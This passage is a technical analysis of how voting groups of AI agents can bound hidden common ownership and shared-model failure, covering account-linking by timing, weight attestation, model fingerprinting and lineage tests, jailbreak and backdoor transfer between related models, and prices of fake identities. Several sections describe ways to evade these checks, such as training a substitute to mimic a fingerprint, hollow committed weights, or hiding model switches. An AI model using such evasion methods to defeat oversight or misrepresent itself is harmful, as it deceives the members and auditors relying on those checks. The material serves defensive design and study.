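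Timing reveals more about common control when investigators compare accounts with each other. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected up to that point. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. That seems likely, although separate programs working through the same list of new posts could also comment at nearly the same time.

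The wording of the comments didn't confirm the link. Li compared numerical representations of the comments' meaning. The four accounts' comments were less alike than those of a typical commenter, and comments by different accounts in the group were about as similar as comments by the same account. Li suggests that either several operators ran the accounts or a single operation deliberately varied its prompts. The operator could have disguised the timing just as easily. Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake, which is true for a person at a keyboard, but any scheduling program can produce a regular or random rhythm.

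### Why shared weights make merging errors more likely

Agents with unrelated owners can resemble each other because they run the same model, use the same framework or read the same instructions. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of Moltbook's content referred to the agent's owner in phrases like "my human". Li traced the wording to the instruction file that Moltbook supplied to agents, so it was not evidence of a single operator. If two firms rent the same model, their agents will often produce similar phrasing, plans and mistakes, even with no shared file to explain the resemblance. If both agents also answer as soon as a proposal arrives, their timing will match too.

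Even a low rate of false matches can ruin a grouping. Suppose 1,000 principals run ten agents each. The 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, of which only 45,000 share an owner. A test that recognises 90% of those pairs and wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand will produce 40,500 true links and about 50,000 false ones. Each agent then has about ten false links on average. If the investigators treat everything connected by a chain of links as one principal, they will count nearly all 10,000 agents as a single principal with one vote.

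Combining traces helps if their errors are independent. Requiring a match on a second, independent test with the same error rates leaves about 50 false links and still finds 81% of the true ones. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) combines traces to answer a related question, whether a program or a person was posting jobs on a marketplace where AI agents hire people. It uses three signs: rapid posting, reused templates, and callback addresses, to which the marketplace's software can send results. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and each of the five busiest accounts that posted through software showed at least two of the signs. For common ownership, a shared callback address would be better evidence than a shared template, which many unrelated users of one model might produce. Combining two tests that both respond to the model's habits, such as one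 for phrasing and one for choices, adds little because they tend to make the same mistakes.

A hostile principal can also cause merging errors on purpose. If it rents the same model as a rival and copies the rival's timing and phrasing, the group may link the two and give them one vote between them. The attacker also loses its separate vote, unless it uses a spare identity. It therefore seems better to respond to a suspected link by asking both members to prove who owns them than by taking a vote away.

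### Penalties that need no names

A group can also discourage hidden control without working out who owns what, by charging members more when they fail at the same time. Ethereum has such a rule. Its voting members, called validators, each put up a deposit, and a validator that signs two contradictory votes loses part of it. Besides a small fixed penalty, the protocol applies a correlation penalty:

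share of deposit lost = 3 × S/T, up to the whole deposit

Here T is all the money at stake, and S is the stake of all validators penalised within about 18 days before or after the offence. If validators with 2% of the stake sign contradictory votes in the same week, each loses 6% of its deposit. If they hold a third of the stake, each loses its whole deposit. The calculation is the same whether one owner or fifty controlled them, so an owner can't reduce the penalty by spreading its stake over more names.

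The penalty's multiplier of three matches the fault bound. A decision on Ethereum becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it, so two contradictory final decisions require at least a third of the stake to vote both ways. At a third, the attackers lose their whole deposits. They could reduce the penalty by spreading their offences over several months, but the attack only works if they all vote both ways on the same decision.

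Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed in 2024 to extend the principle to validators that miss a vote. The penalty for a missed vote, which ordinarily doesn't depend on how many others missed it, would rise when more validators than usual missed the same one. An operator with thousands of validators on one server would then pay more for an outage than small operators whose machines fail at different times. To avoid the higher penalty, the operator would have to move its validators to separate equipment, which would remove both the shared cause of failure and the evidence of it. But the validators would still have one owner, and that owner would pay no extra penalty until it told them all to cheat.

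A group of AI agents could copy these rules if its members put up deposits. Suppose 100 members deposit $1,000 each and the group uses Ethereum's formula. If only one member votes both ways, it loses $30. If twenty do so together, each loses $600, or $12,000 in all. The group doesn't need to know whether they share an owner.

Two contradictory signatures are proof in themselves, but a bad judgement may not come to light for months, if ever. If a group also charged for bad judgements, unrelated firms that rent the same model would pay as if they were one firm. This isn't a merging error, because the charge is for failing together, not for having a common owner. The charge would give firms a reason to avoid the most popular model, though they could also escape it by abstaining on difficult questions. A firm that wanted a less common model would first have to find out which models the other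 members really run.

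## How can the model behind an instance be established?

It is simplest to ask a member's principal which model the member runs, but a bound on model families needs better evidence. Suppose 16 principals declare four families, W, X, Y and Z, four principals to each. The group should then tolerate the failure of one whole family and one more principal. But if the four principals that declared Z actually run X, a backdoor in X corrupts eight principals. Two quorums may then share only principals that run X, as in the grid where company A ran X under four labels, so the group can make two contradictory decisions.

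A Z firm might misstate its model because X is cheaper or because the group asked for variety, and an ordinary registry would not expose this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* criticises an earlier identity scheme in which a hash of the model (a short code computed from its weights) is only an entry in the agent's identity document, and an outside issuer vouches for it. An owner could register the correct hash, build a good reputation and then swap in another model. SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying software, doesn't help, because it identifies the running machine or container but does not identify the weights inside.

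If the firm buys access through an intermediary, it may not know which model it is using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that resell well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used, and tested three of them on eight models each. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a few crafted questions and matches the answers against a database of known models.

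LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 combinations to a different model from the one advertised. Seven of these matches were to another model from the same developer, and four were to a model from a different developer. Among those four, two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one service's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues treat such a match as support for substitution but not as proof. LLMmap can only match a service to models in its database, so the real substitute may be a different model.

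### Signing a hash of the weights

Some processors can run software in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Attestation uses such hardware to produce a signed statement of what is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) and *Attestable Audit* (2026) describe designs of this kind, which in simplified form work as follows:

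1. The processor starts the protected area and records a hash of the software it loads there.
2. That software loads the model's weights and computes a hash of them.
3. The other members send a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs both hashes and the nonce with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The members check the signature and compare the hashes with the values they expect.

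The nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old signature. The members also need to read the software's source code, since they can trust the second hash only if they trust the program that computed it. If everything matches, the machine loaded the expected weights.

An attested model can still receive any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), use any tools and read any documents. Two firms with matching hashes share the model's flaws, but one may have told its model to approve everything. *Trusted Model Environment* adds a second signed statement that ties the model, the system prompt and the input to the output. A voting group would need this statement in any case, because a firm could otherwise keep one attested machine for inspections and get its votes from another model.

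Updates are another gap in that design. The software hashes the weights once, at startup, so members have to ask again after every restart. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models that run on a user's device, repeats the check while the model is running. A timer in the protected area triggers a test of a few randomly chosen layers, and a failed test resets the device.

Hashes are also too strict for counting families. Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so two fine-tuned versions of X have unrelated hashes. Hashes can prove that two firms run the same model, but not that their models are unrelated.

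*Attestable Audit* suggests a way around this that also works for closed models. An outside auditor examines the secret weights inside a protected machine and signs a verdict about them, and other members see only the verdict and the hash. The paper's example is a score for how well the model resists prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions). An auditor could in principle test ancestry the same way by also loading the suspected parent's weights, although the developers of both models would have to cooperate.

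Members can also check a computation without special hardware. *TOPLOC* (2025) hashes some of the model's internal values while it runs, and a checker with the same weights recomputes them. In its experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. If the weights are secret, a provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof that it used the weights it committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that this may guarantee little, because a provider can declare a large model, fill most of it with zeros and simple patterns, and compute only a much smaller model inside it. The proof remains valid because the provider committed to those weights.

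### Testing a service by its answers

Outsiders who can't inspect the machine can send it prompts and compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Model Equality Testing, a method from 2025, measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they match. It then calculates

D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

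If one model wrote both sets, D should be close to zero, and the tester rejects the service's claim when D is larger than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 600 requests to services whose true models they knew. The test wrongly rejected honest services 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions. LLMmap made fewer errors with 100 queries per service, wrongly rejecting honest services 3% of the time and missing 5% of substitutions.

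These rates assume that an honest service behaves like the reference copy, and it often doesn't. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing tests on coding services that honestly ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Three of the tests, including Model Equality Testing, rejected every service that had only switched off the model's reasoning mode. More data makes false rejections more likely, because a larger sample makes the real difference between the honest service and the reference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues used their own measurements and a single reference, the average false rejection rate on open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of coding tasks to four.

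Their remedy is to take reference samples from every configuration the provider may use, and to reject the claim only if the service fits none of them. Each batch has three coding tasks, each in two versions, and the auditor adds some separate probes. False rejections stayed within the intended 5% in all 18 settings they tried, allowing for sampling error.

The detection score is the probability that a random substitute looks more suspicious than a random honest service, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method averaged 0.992, and no earlier test exceeded 0.77. It scored 1.000 on fine-tuned versions of the claimed model, 0.998 on compressed versions, and 0.877 on blends of the claimed model with a sibling model.

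The equality test's sensitivity to compression helps customers more than it helps a voting group. Someone who pays for the full version of X has reason to object to a compressed copy, but for a fault bound the copy is still X. A failed equality test therefore shows that a member doesn't run exactly the declared model, but not whether it belongs to a different family.

Services may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this with about 200 requests, in four steps.

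1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising each word is, compared with how surprising the model expects the next word to be. Dividing the total excess by its standard deviation gives the answer's score, z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ², where sₜ is the surprise at word t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance.
2. The auditor picks the one temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This absorbs honest differences in settings, which shift the whole batch together.
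3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. The auditor flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold, set by running the same procedure on the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient result.

If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 answers from an honest service would contain about 0.3 scoring above 3. If a service replaces 10% of its answers, about twenty in the batch come from the wrong model, and some of these score far above 3.

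On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. At 10% substitution, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. In the settings where the study compared them, Model Equality Testing and another earlier test detected none once their thresholds also had to allow for the legitimate configurations. Qwen3.6-27B, sold as the newer Qwen3.8-27B, was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the test detected a third party's copy of Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time but never detected the developer's own copy. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models.

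If a member of a voting group only returns "approve" or "reject", a tester has almost nothing to analyse, so the group would have to require members to give written reasons or accept test prompts. A dishonest member could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the declared model, using a substitute for everything else. Lu and colleagues make the tests harder to recognise by auditing through ordinary coding work. An attacker can also train the substitute to pass the tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

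### Finding a model's parent

Lineage tests ask whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, propose one that needs only the models' answers. The tester sends T short random prompts to the suspect g and the possible parent f, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation such as "To be or not to". The tester then records the share of prompts on which both produce the same next token (a word or part of one):

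μ = (number of prompts where f and g agree) / T

No fixed value of μ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree sometimes. The tester therefore measures how often g agrees with several control models that are not its parents, and concludes that g derives from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with any control. Suppose g agrees with f on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. The difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the tester would conclude that f is the parent. If g had agreed with the control on 510, the tester could not conclude this, because chance could easily produce a difference of 10 prompts.

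On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of all real links. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and their makers weren't trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues leave for future work the case where an owner disguises a model's answers.

For a fault bound, missing a link is more dangerous than including a false one, because the group may then overestimate the failures it can survive. A false link only makes the group prepare for a bigger failure than can happen, so it may overestimate how many members it needs.

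Tests that read the weights hold up better against ordinary changes. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weight matrices. Llama2-7B's fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning that badly damaged the model, including tuning that tried to make it resemble Qwen2.5-7B. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), the main similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after compressing the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight, deleting up to 30% of the weights, or merging two relatives. A finer measure dropped under 4-bit compression and heavier deletion, so it indicates how much the model has been changed. However, in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), scores for two weight-based fingerprints fell clearly on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the score for a fingerprint of how the model processes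 its input stayed near 1.

A developer can also train a model in advance to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then test a suspect model through its ordinary interface. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), these fingerprints survived compression, and most survived fine-tuning. *CTCC* (2025) reports that an older method, ProFLingo, withstood merging and fine-tuning better than the deletion of weights.

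Distilled models are harder to trace because the student can start from a different model from its teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 but started as a Qwen model. *Who Built This Model?* compared it with its Qwen base and found an almost perfect match. A test of weights therefore identifies the model the student started from, but not its teacher.

A watermark, which is a statistical preference for certain words, can reveal the teacher if the developer built one into it. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a student trained on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher picked up the preference. The test wrongly flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so a tester needs such students for comparison.

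*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify a model's teacher without a watermark. It compares the model with its own earlier version to find which candidate teacher's answers the newer version has come to prefer. The paper notes that today's models have learned so much from one another that the true teacher is often unclear.

### What counts as the same family?

Shared ancestry matters to a fault bound only because related models may fail on the same input. Attacks on fine-tuned models suggest they often do. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) wrote jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training) using only public base models, then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks written on a model's own base worked significantly better than those written on unrelated bases. A firm that privately fine-tunes a public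 model is therefore still exposed to attacks developed on the public version.

How exposed it is can depend on the direction of the attack. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured how often an attack built on one model worked on another. These four models are all relatives of Mistral:

| Pair | Attack built on the first, tried on the second | Built on the second, tried on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and NeuralChat | 72% | 25% |
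| Hermes-2 and NeuralChat | 75% | 13% |
| Hermes-2 and Zephyr | 58% | 11% |

A fault bound should use the higher figure in each row, because an attacker can choose whichever model gives the better result.

Distilled students can inherit faults too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 380 pairs of open models. When two models had similar internal representations of ordinary prompts, a jailbreak that was strong against one tended to work on the other, and this held for every very similar pair. They then trained some models on the harmless answers of models from other developers. The students became more similar to their teachers, and jailbreaks written for a student then worked better on its teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows that a backdoor can also pass from teacher to student when the attacker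 chooses the trigger well.

Even filtering the training data may not prevent this. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait. For example, it can pick up a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most reliably when teacher and student derive from the same model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it can also happen between models that don't share starting weights, training text or architecture.

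The hardest models to tell apart are those trained in separate runs on similar data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained three base models with the same recipe, then ran the final training stage four times on each, producing twelve models. Pairs that shared a base were consistently more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them, but pairs with different bases still had vulnerability correlations of 0.79 to 0.83. Training a second model from scratch with the same recipe therefore removed only a small part of the overlap, though the size of that part is uncertain because there were only three base models.

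Family names are a poor guide to which model is behind an instance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors measure models' behaviour and check it against the failures they care about.

Models can be more or less related, but a fail-prone set either contains a member or doesn't, so the group has to decide how closely related two members' models must be to put them in the same set. Members that share weights or a base model should go in the same set, because the evidence for grouping them is strong and tests can often detect the link. Models that one developer trained separately on similar data probably belong together as well, if the group has enough members to allow it.

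A distilled student belongs in both its base model's set and its teacher's. Suppose two Z firms in the group of 16 run a Z model that learned from X. The set for X then has six members instead of four, and the sets for W, X and Y cover all but two principals. The group can still lose one family, but it can no longer lose another principal as well. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, a group might have to include some Chinese models in Claude's set. Nobody outside those companies can say how many of Claude's weaknesses the students would share.

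### Agents that use several models

An agent may use one model to read documents and another to make decisions. Tests can detect some mixtures. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates, on 16 models, a method for identifying the model behind a service. When the service mixes two models, the method estimates each one's share of the answers.

For a fault bound, though, what each model does matters more than its share of the answers. Even if X only reads the proposals and handles 5% of an agent's requests, a backdoor in X can still determine the agent's vote. The group should therefore list the agent under every model whose failure could change its vote. If all four Z firms in the group of 16 used X this way, the set for X would grow to eight, and the group would be no better off than when those firms lied about running Z.

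A firm can avoid much of this by having X and Z judge each proposal separately and approving it only if both approve. A flaw in X alone then can't make the firm approve something harmful, though it can make the firm refuse something good. In He and Yu's terms, the firm adds to u, the support the group can't use, instead of e, the approvals of invalid actions.

A mid-conversation switch between models is hard to detect from text. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that takes over partway can pick up the fingerprint of the one before it. A dishonest service could hide the switch by making it late and leaving the first model's text in the history. Signed statements identifying the weights behind each output would avoid the problem, but an agent that uses models from three providers would need all three to issue them.

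## What honest-fraction guarantee can still be stated?

Credentials, behavioural traces and model tests all make mistakes, and a fault bound on principals has to allow for them. Let P be the number of entries on a group's register of principals. Suppose that k hostile parties are on the register, each under as many as s names, and that attackers have also taken over h honest principals. As many as ks + h entries are then bad, and n > 3f becomes

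P > 3(ks + h)

With P = 100, s = 10 and h = 2, three hostile parties make 3 × 10 + 2 = 32 entries bad, and the bound holds because 100 > 3 × 32 = 96. Four hostile parties make 42 entries bad, and the bound fails because 100 < 3 × 42 = 126. In the second case, the 100 entries belong to only 64 separate parties, six of which are bad. The group appears to tolerate nearly a third of its entries being bad, but it fails when fewer than a tenth of the real parties are.

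### The assumptions behind the bound

With three hostile parties and a quorum of 67 entries, the group never makes two contradictory decisions, and it keeps making decisions as long as messages eventually arrive. This holds if:

- every member uses the same register, and nobody changes it during a vote
- each entry has one vote, signed with a key that outsiders can't forge
- the hostile parties hold at most ks entries between them, including any that they rent or run through nominees
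- at most h other entries are bad, whether because somebody stole an account or because an agent acted against its owner's wishes
- no shared cause, such as a flaw in a common model, makes further entries fail.

Even then the decisions may be wrong. He and Yu proved that votes and signatures alone can't show that an approved action is correct.

The limit on hostile entries is the hardest to justify. Only the total matters, so one party with 32 names does as much damage as 32 parties with one name each, and either would break the bound in the example. An average over ordinary owners is a poor estimate of s, because the attacker is likely to be the owner with the most names.

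The bound has no separate term for merging errors because they reduce P. In the example with three hostile parties, the bound would still hold if investigators wrongly merged away three honest entries (97 > 96), but not if they merged away four.

### What it costs to break the bound

An attacker who adds entries also raises P, so it is easier to work out the cost from the number of honest principals, H, including any that attackers have since taken over. Substituting P = H + ks gives

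H > 2ks + 3h

The attacker therefore needs (H − 3h)/2 entries. If each costs c and nobody has compromised an honest principal, breaking the bound costs about cH/2. With 100 honest principals and c = $50, the attacker needs 50 entries, which cost $2,500. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. An attacker needs τN/(1 − τ) identities, rounded up, to hold a share τ of the votes against N honest identities. For a share of one third, this is N/2.

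Taking over an honest principal saves the attacker the price of one and a half entries, because it removes an honest vote as well as adding a dishonest one. At $50 per entry, a stolen account is worth $75 to the attacker.

Several markets show what false identities cost. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge for the text-message codes needed to open a new account. AMLTRIX, which researches financial crime, reviewed 25 underground markets over five days for fuller identities, which SC Media describes as scans of identity documents with matching selfies. Mitchell (2026), in *Dark web sells UK ID packs to bypass bank biometrics*, reports the prices AMLTRIX found by country.

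| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code, UK | $0.10 | $5 |
| Text-message code, US | $0.26 | $13 |
| Text-message code, Japan | $4.93 | About $250 |
| Identity package, UK | $30–35 | $1,500–1,750 |
| Identity package, US | $45–100 | $2,250–5,000 |
| Cryptocurrency account that has already passed its checks | $200–400 | $10,000–20,000 |

The assumed $50 is therefore within the price range for an American identity package. If the group checked only phone numbers, breaking the bound could cost less than a restaurant meal.

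The identity packages have asking prices, which don't show how often a package gets its buyer through a check. The Cambridge researchers did test some codes, and their attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another, so the real cost per account can be several times the listed price. Neither survey includes a price for a credential that a real person lends willingly, which would pass every check on the document and the face.

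Sharing pushes the cost the other way. If a resource costs K and can support m identities, and each identity also needs a further expense a, then

c = K/m + a

when the attacker uses the resource fully. Maleki and colleagues apply this to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code cost 14 cents and covered one account, while a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five. With about half a cent per account for other expenses, an account with its own code cost 14.6 cents, and one that shared a SIM card cost between 3.4 and 9.0 cents. A defender who assumed one purchase per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If the same factors applied to the voting group, its $2,500 would shrink to somewhere between $600 and $1,500.

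Charging more doesn't necessarily help. In Maleki and colleagues' example with the more expensive SIM card, a higher price for codes hurts honest newcomers, who buy one code each, but not the attacker, who buys SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number removes the attacker's saving without raising the price for someone who needs only one. Tor loosened its limit in 2023, from two relays per network address to eight. An attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays that help visitors find hidden sites needed 938 relays in either case, but could now fit them on 118 addresses instead of 469. Maleki and colleagues estimate that the change cut the cost of the attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a relay.

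Whether breaking the bound costs enough to deter an attacker depends on the value of what the group decides. An attacker would gain far more than $2,500 by controlling a group that awards million-dollar contracts, and could reuse the same 50 entries in every later vote. Nag makes a similar comparison for the BRACE market, giving an inequality for the lowest cost per identity at which Sybils stop being profitable in a large market. The inequality compares that cost with what a principal could gain by misreporting and by moving prices. A voting group could also try to make Sybils unprofitable, though it would have to estimate how much an attacker might gain from any decision it could make.

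### Which limit binds first, owners or models?

The bound on P assumes that no shared model fails. To drop that assumption, the group can apply the family rule, under which the principals outside the three largest model families must number more than three times the other bad principals. Let R be the number of register entries outside those families, and d the number of honest principals that run a different model from the one they declared. The rule becomes

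R > 3(ks + h + d)

Suppose the 100 entries divide into families of 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 4 and 3, as in the earlier example of the rule. Then R = 20, which allows for six bad entries outside the failing family, or eleven if honest members' software signs only once.

The table assumes h = 2 and that everybody declared the right model.

| Names per hostile party (s) | Hostile parties tolerated if no model fails | The same, if any one model family may fail too | The same, if honest members sign only once |
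|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The limit from shared models is always reached first because R is smaller than P. With ten names per hostile party, the group that could survive three hostile parties can't survive any if it must also survive a bad model. Spreading the entries evenly over four families would let it survive one hostile party as well as a bad model, but only if honest members sign once. Two principals that misreported their model would use up two of the six places in the third column, which is half of what is left after h.

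The cost of an attack also falls. Suppose 100 honest principals divide among the families as above, and an attacker knows a phrase that makes one popular model approve anything. Seven false entries under the most popular models are enough to void the guarantee, because 20 < 3 × 7. At $50 each, they cost $350 instead of $2,500, plus whatever the attacker spent finding the phrase. False entries under rarer models add to the 20, so the attacker may need as many as ten.

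A group can reasonably decide that losing a whole model family is too unlikely to plan for. It would then state the bound on P and acknowledge that a flaw in the most popular model could defeat it.

### A game in which extra copies gain nothing

Some designs make the number of copies matter less, so the group needs to know less about which principal owns which copies, but their guarantees cover narrower tasks than voting.

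*Game of Coding* (Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies a program, the data collector, that needs a number it can't compute itself, such as the result of a machine-learning task. Several nodes send answers and earn a reward if the collector accepts them. An honest node's answer is off by at most Δ. The collector accepts the whole batch if the highest and lowest answers differ by no more than ηΔ, where η is a threshold published in advance. Its estimate is the midpoint of those two answers.

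Suppose the right answer is 100, Δ is 1, η is 4, and the one honest node answers exactly 100. A single attacker can answer 104, which moves the estimate to 102. A second copy that answers between 100 and 104 doesn't change the estimate. If the second copy answers 99, the range becomes five and the collector rejects the batch, unless the attacker lowers its high answer to 103. The estimate is then 101, which is closer to the right answer. The attacker does best by controlling one end of the range, which takes only one node. Nodehi and colleagues show that, when both sides play as well as they can, the outcome depends on the number of honest nodes but not on the number of hostile ones.

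The result assumes at least one honest node and an attacker who wants the collector to accept the batch, either for the reward or because a rejected answer can't mislead anyone. It also assumes the collector knows what the attacker values. Nodehi and colleagues relax this last assumption by having the collector try different thresholds and count how often it accepts, but the method works only if the attacker doesn't plan ahead to mislead the collector.

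The collector gives up some accuracy for this resistance. In one example, its best threshold is 6.75, at which it accepts 81% of batches and the typical error is about three times the largest error an honest node could make. The strictest sensible threshold, η = 2, would cut the typical error by more than half, but the collector would accept only 37% of batches. In another example, the two sides' interests are so opposed that the collector never accepts anything. An attacker who only wants to stop the group can always do so by sending one absurd number.

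Copies also become useful to an attacker again if the collector doesn't ask every node. Suppose it draws five at random from a pool of 100 honest nodes and 900 copies run by one party. About 59% of such draws contain no honest node, which lets the attacker choose the answer.

*Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) lists extensions from single numbers to vectors and to multi-round model training. These could suit agents that estimate a price or a probability. A vote to approve or refuse has no midpoint, so the result doesn't apply to it.

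### Limits on the trust given to strangers

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system for markets where anyone can register any number of agents. Each agent may trust agents it knows up to a limited amount of money. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these trust links can together carry the whole sum from buyer to seller.

Suppose only two honest agents extend trust to a fraudster, $10 each. The fraudster can create any number of false agents that extend any amount of trust to one another, but every chain of trust from an honest buyer to any of them must use one of those two $10 links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk. The general theorem is that the losses honest agents face at any moment cannot exceed the total trust they extend to hostile agents.

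For this to work, the same $10 must not support two payments at once. A program on a blockchain reserves the trust along the chain when it makes the payment, and the buyer's feedback then settles the reservation:

- After good feedback, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer extends new trust to the seller equal to the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again.
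- After bad feedback, the reserved trust is gone for good.

A newcomer can buy its first trust from one of several "TrustRoots", agents that the system assumes are honest. A nonrefundable fee of W buys W of trust, so a fraudster must spend a dollar for each dollar of exposure gained this way.

The researchers added up to 10,000 false agents to a network. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false agents under two simple policies that turned total reputation into spending limits, but stayed constant under AgentValve.

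The theorem requires a secure blockchain as well as honest TrustRoots. It also limits the money at risk at any one moment, not the total a fraudster can steal over time. If a buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the fraudster can take another $20. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a hostile buyer can tie up other agents' trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass.

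A hostile buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by paying through them and then leaving bad feedback. AgentValve limits this damage to (L − 1) times what the hostile agents have paid honest ones, where L is the maximum number of links in a payment chain. With a limit of six links, $100 in payments could destroy up to $500 of trust.

Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage too. On a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, only half of the requested payments went through, even under the most generous limits the researchers reported. Most of the others failed because the agents hadn't extended enough trust to carry them. The researchers expect this to improve as the market grows, and nearly all payments succeeded on larger simulated networks.

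SumUp, an earlier system, uses trust links to limit votes. Suppose 100 honest members all get their votes through, and the trust they extend to an attacker's agents is enough to carry C votes. The attacker then has at most C votes, however many names it uses, and the fault bound holds if 100 > 2C, or C ≤ 49. The voting group would no longer need to know s, but it would need to estimate how often its honest members trust the wrong agents.

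### Money or computing in place of heads

Weighting votes by stake or computing work removes the gain from extra identities. The fault bound then applies to the total stake or work, and hostile members must hold less than a third of it.

If 100 honest principals deposit $1,000 each, an attacker has to deposit $50,000 to hold a third of the total. That is twenty times the $2,500 that false entries would cost, but the attacker gets the deposit back unless the group has grounds to take it. Under a penalty like Ethereum's, the attacker would lose the deposit for casting contradictory votes, but not for votes that only supported bad decisions.

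Unequal deposits carry the same danger as unequal votes. If one principal deposits $60,000 and 99 others deposit $1,000 each, an intruder who takes over the large account holds 38% of the stake and can halt the group. Weighting by computing work has a similar problem because, as Maleki and colleagues point out, operators who share facilities get the same influence for less money, so influence tends to concentrate.

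Stake also doesn't show which models the owners use. Owners who together hold 45% of the deposits may all rent the same model, so the group would have to apply the family rule to deposits instead of entries.

Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard in which a council of AI agents, each with money at stake, answers a question. Each agent commits to a sealed answer before any agent reveals one. Xia and colleagues find no unified security analysis that treats AI agents as participants in blockchain protocols. They also note known takeover risks on networks such as Steem and TRON, which use a form of stake-weighted voting.

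### Which guarantees remain?

All the results below have proofs, but some of the proofs start from numbers that the group can only estimate.

| Guarantee | What has to be true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictory decisions if n > 3f | No more than f of the counted units are bad | Proved for any unit |
| Extra copies gain nothing in the game of coding | One honest node, and an attacker who wants acceptance | Proved |
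| Money at risk stays within the trust extended to hostile agents | Honest TrustRoots and a secure blockchain | Proved |
| No contradictory decisions under stake voting | Hostile members hold less than a third of the stake | Proved |
| P > 3(ks + h) protects the group | Sound limits on s and h, and no shared failure | Conditional on attributing entries to owners |
| R > 3(ks + h + d) protects it from a bad model as well | Sound limits on s, h and d | Conditional on attributing entries to owners and models |
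| A stated share of anonymous agents is honest | One party can't enter more than once | Impossible in an open population |

The last guarantee is impossible because Douceur showed that strangers can't prove they are distinct without a trusted authority. The cost formula leads to the same conclusion, because when a new name is almost free, c is close to zero, and so is cH/2 for any realistic number of honest members.

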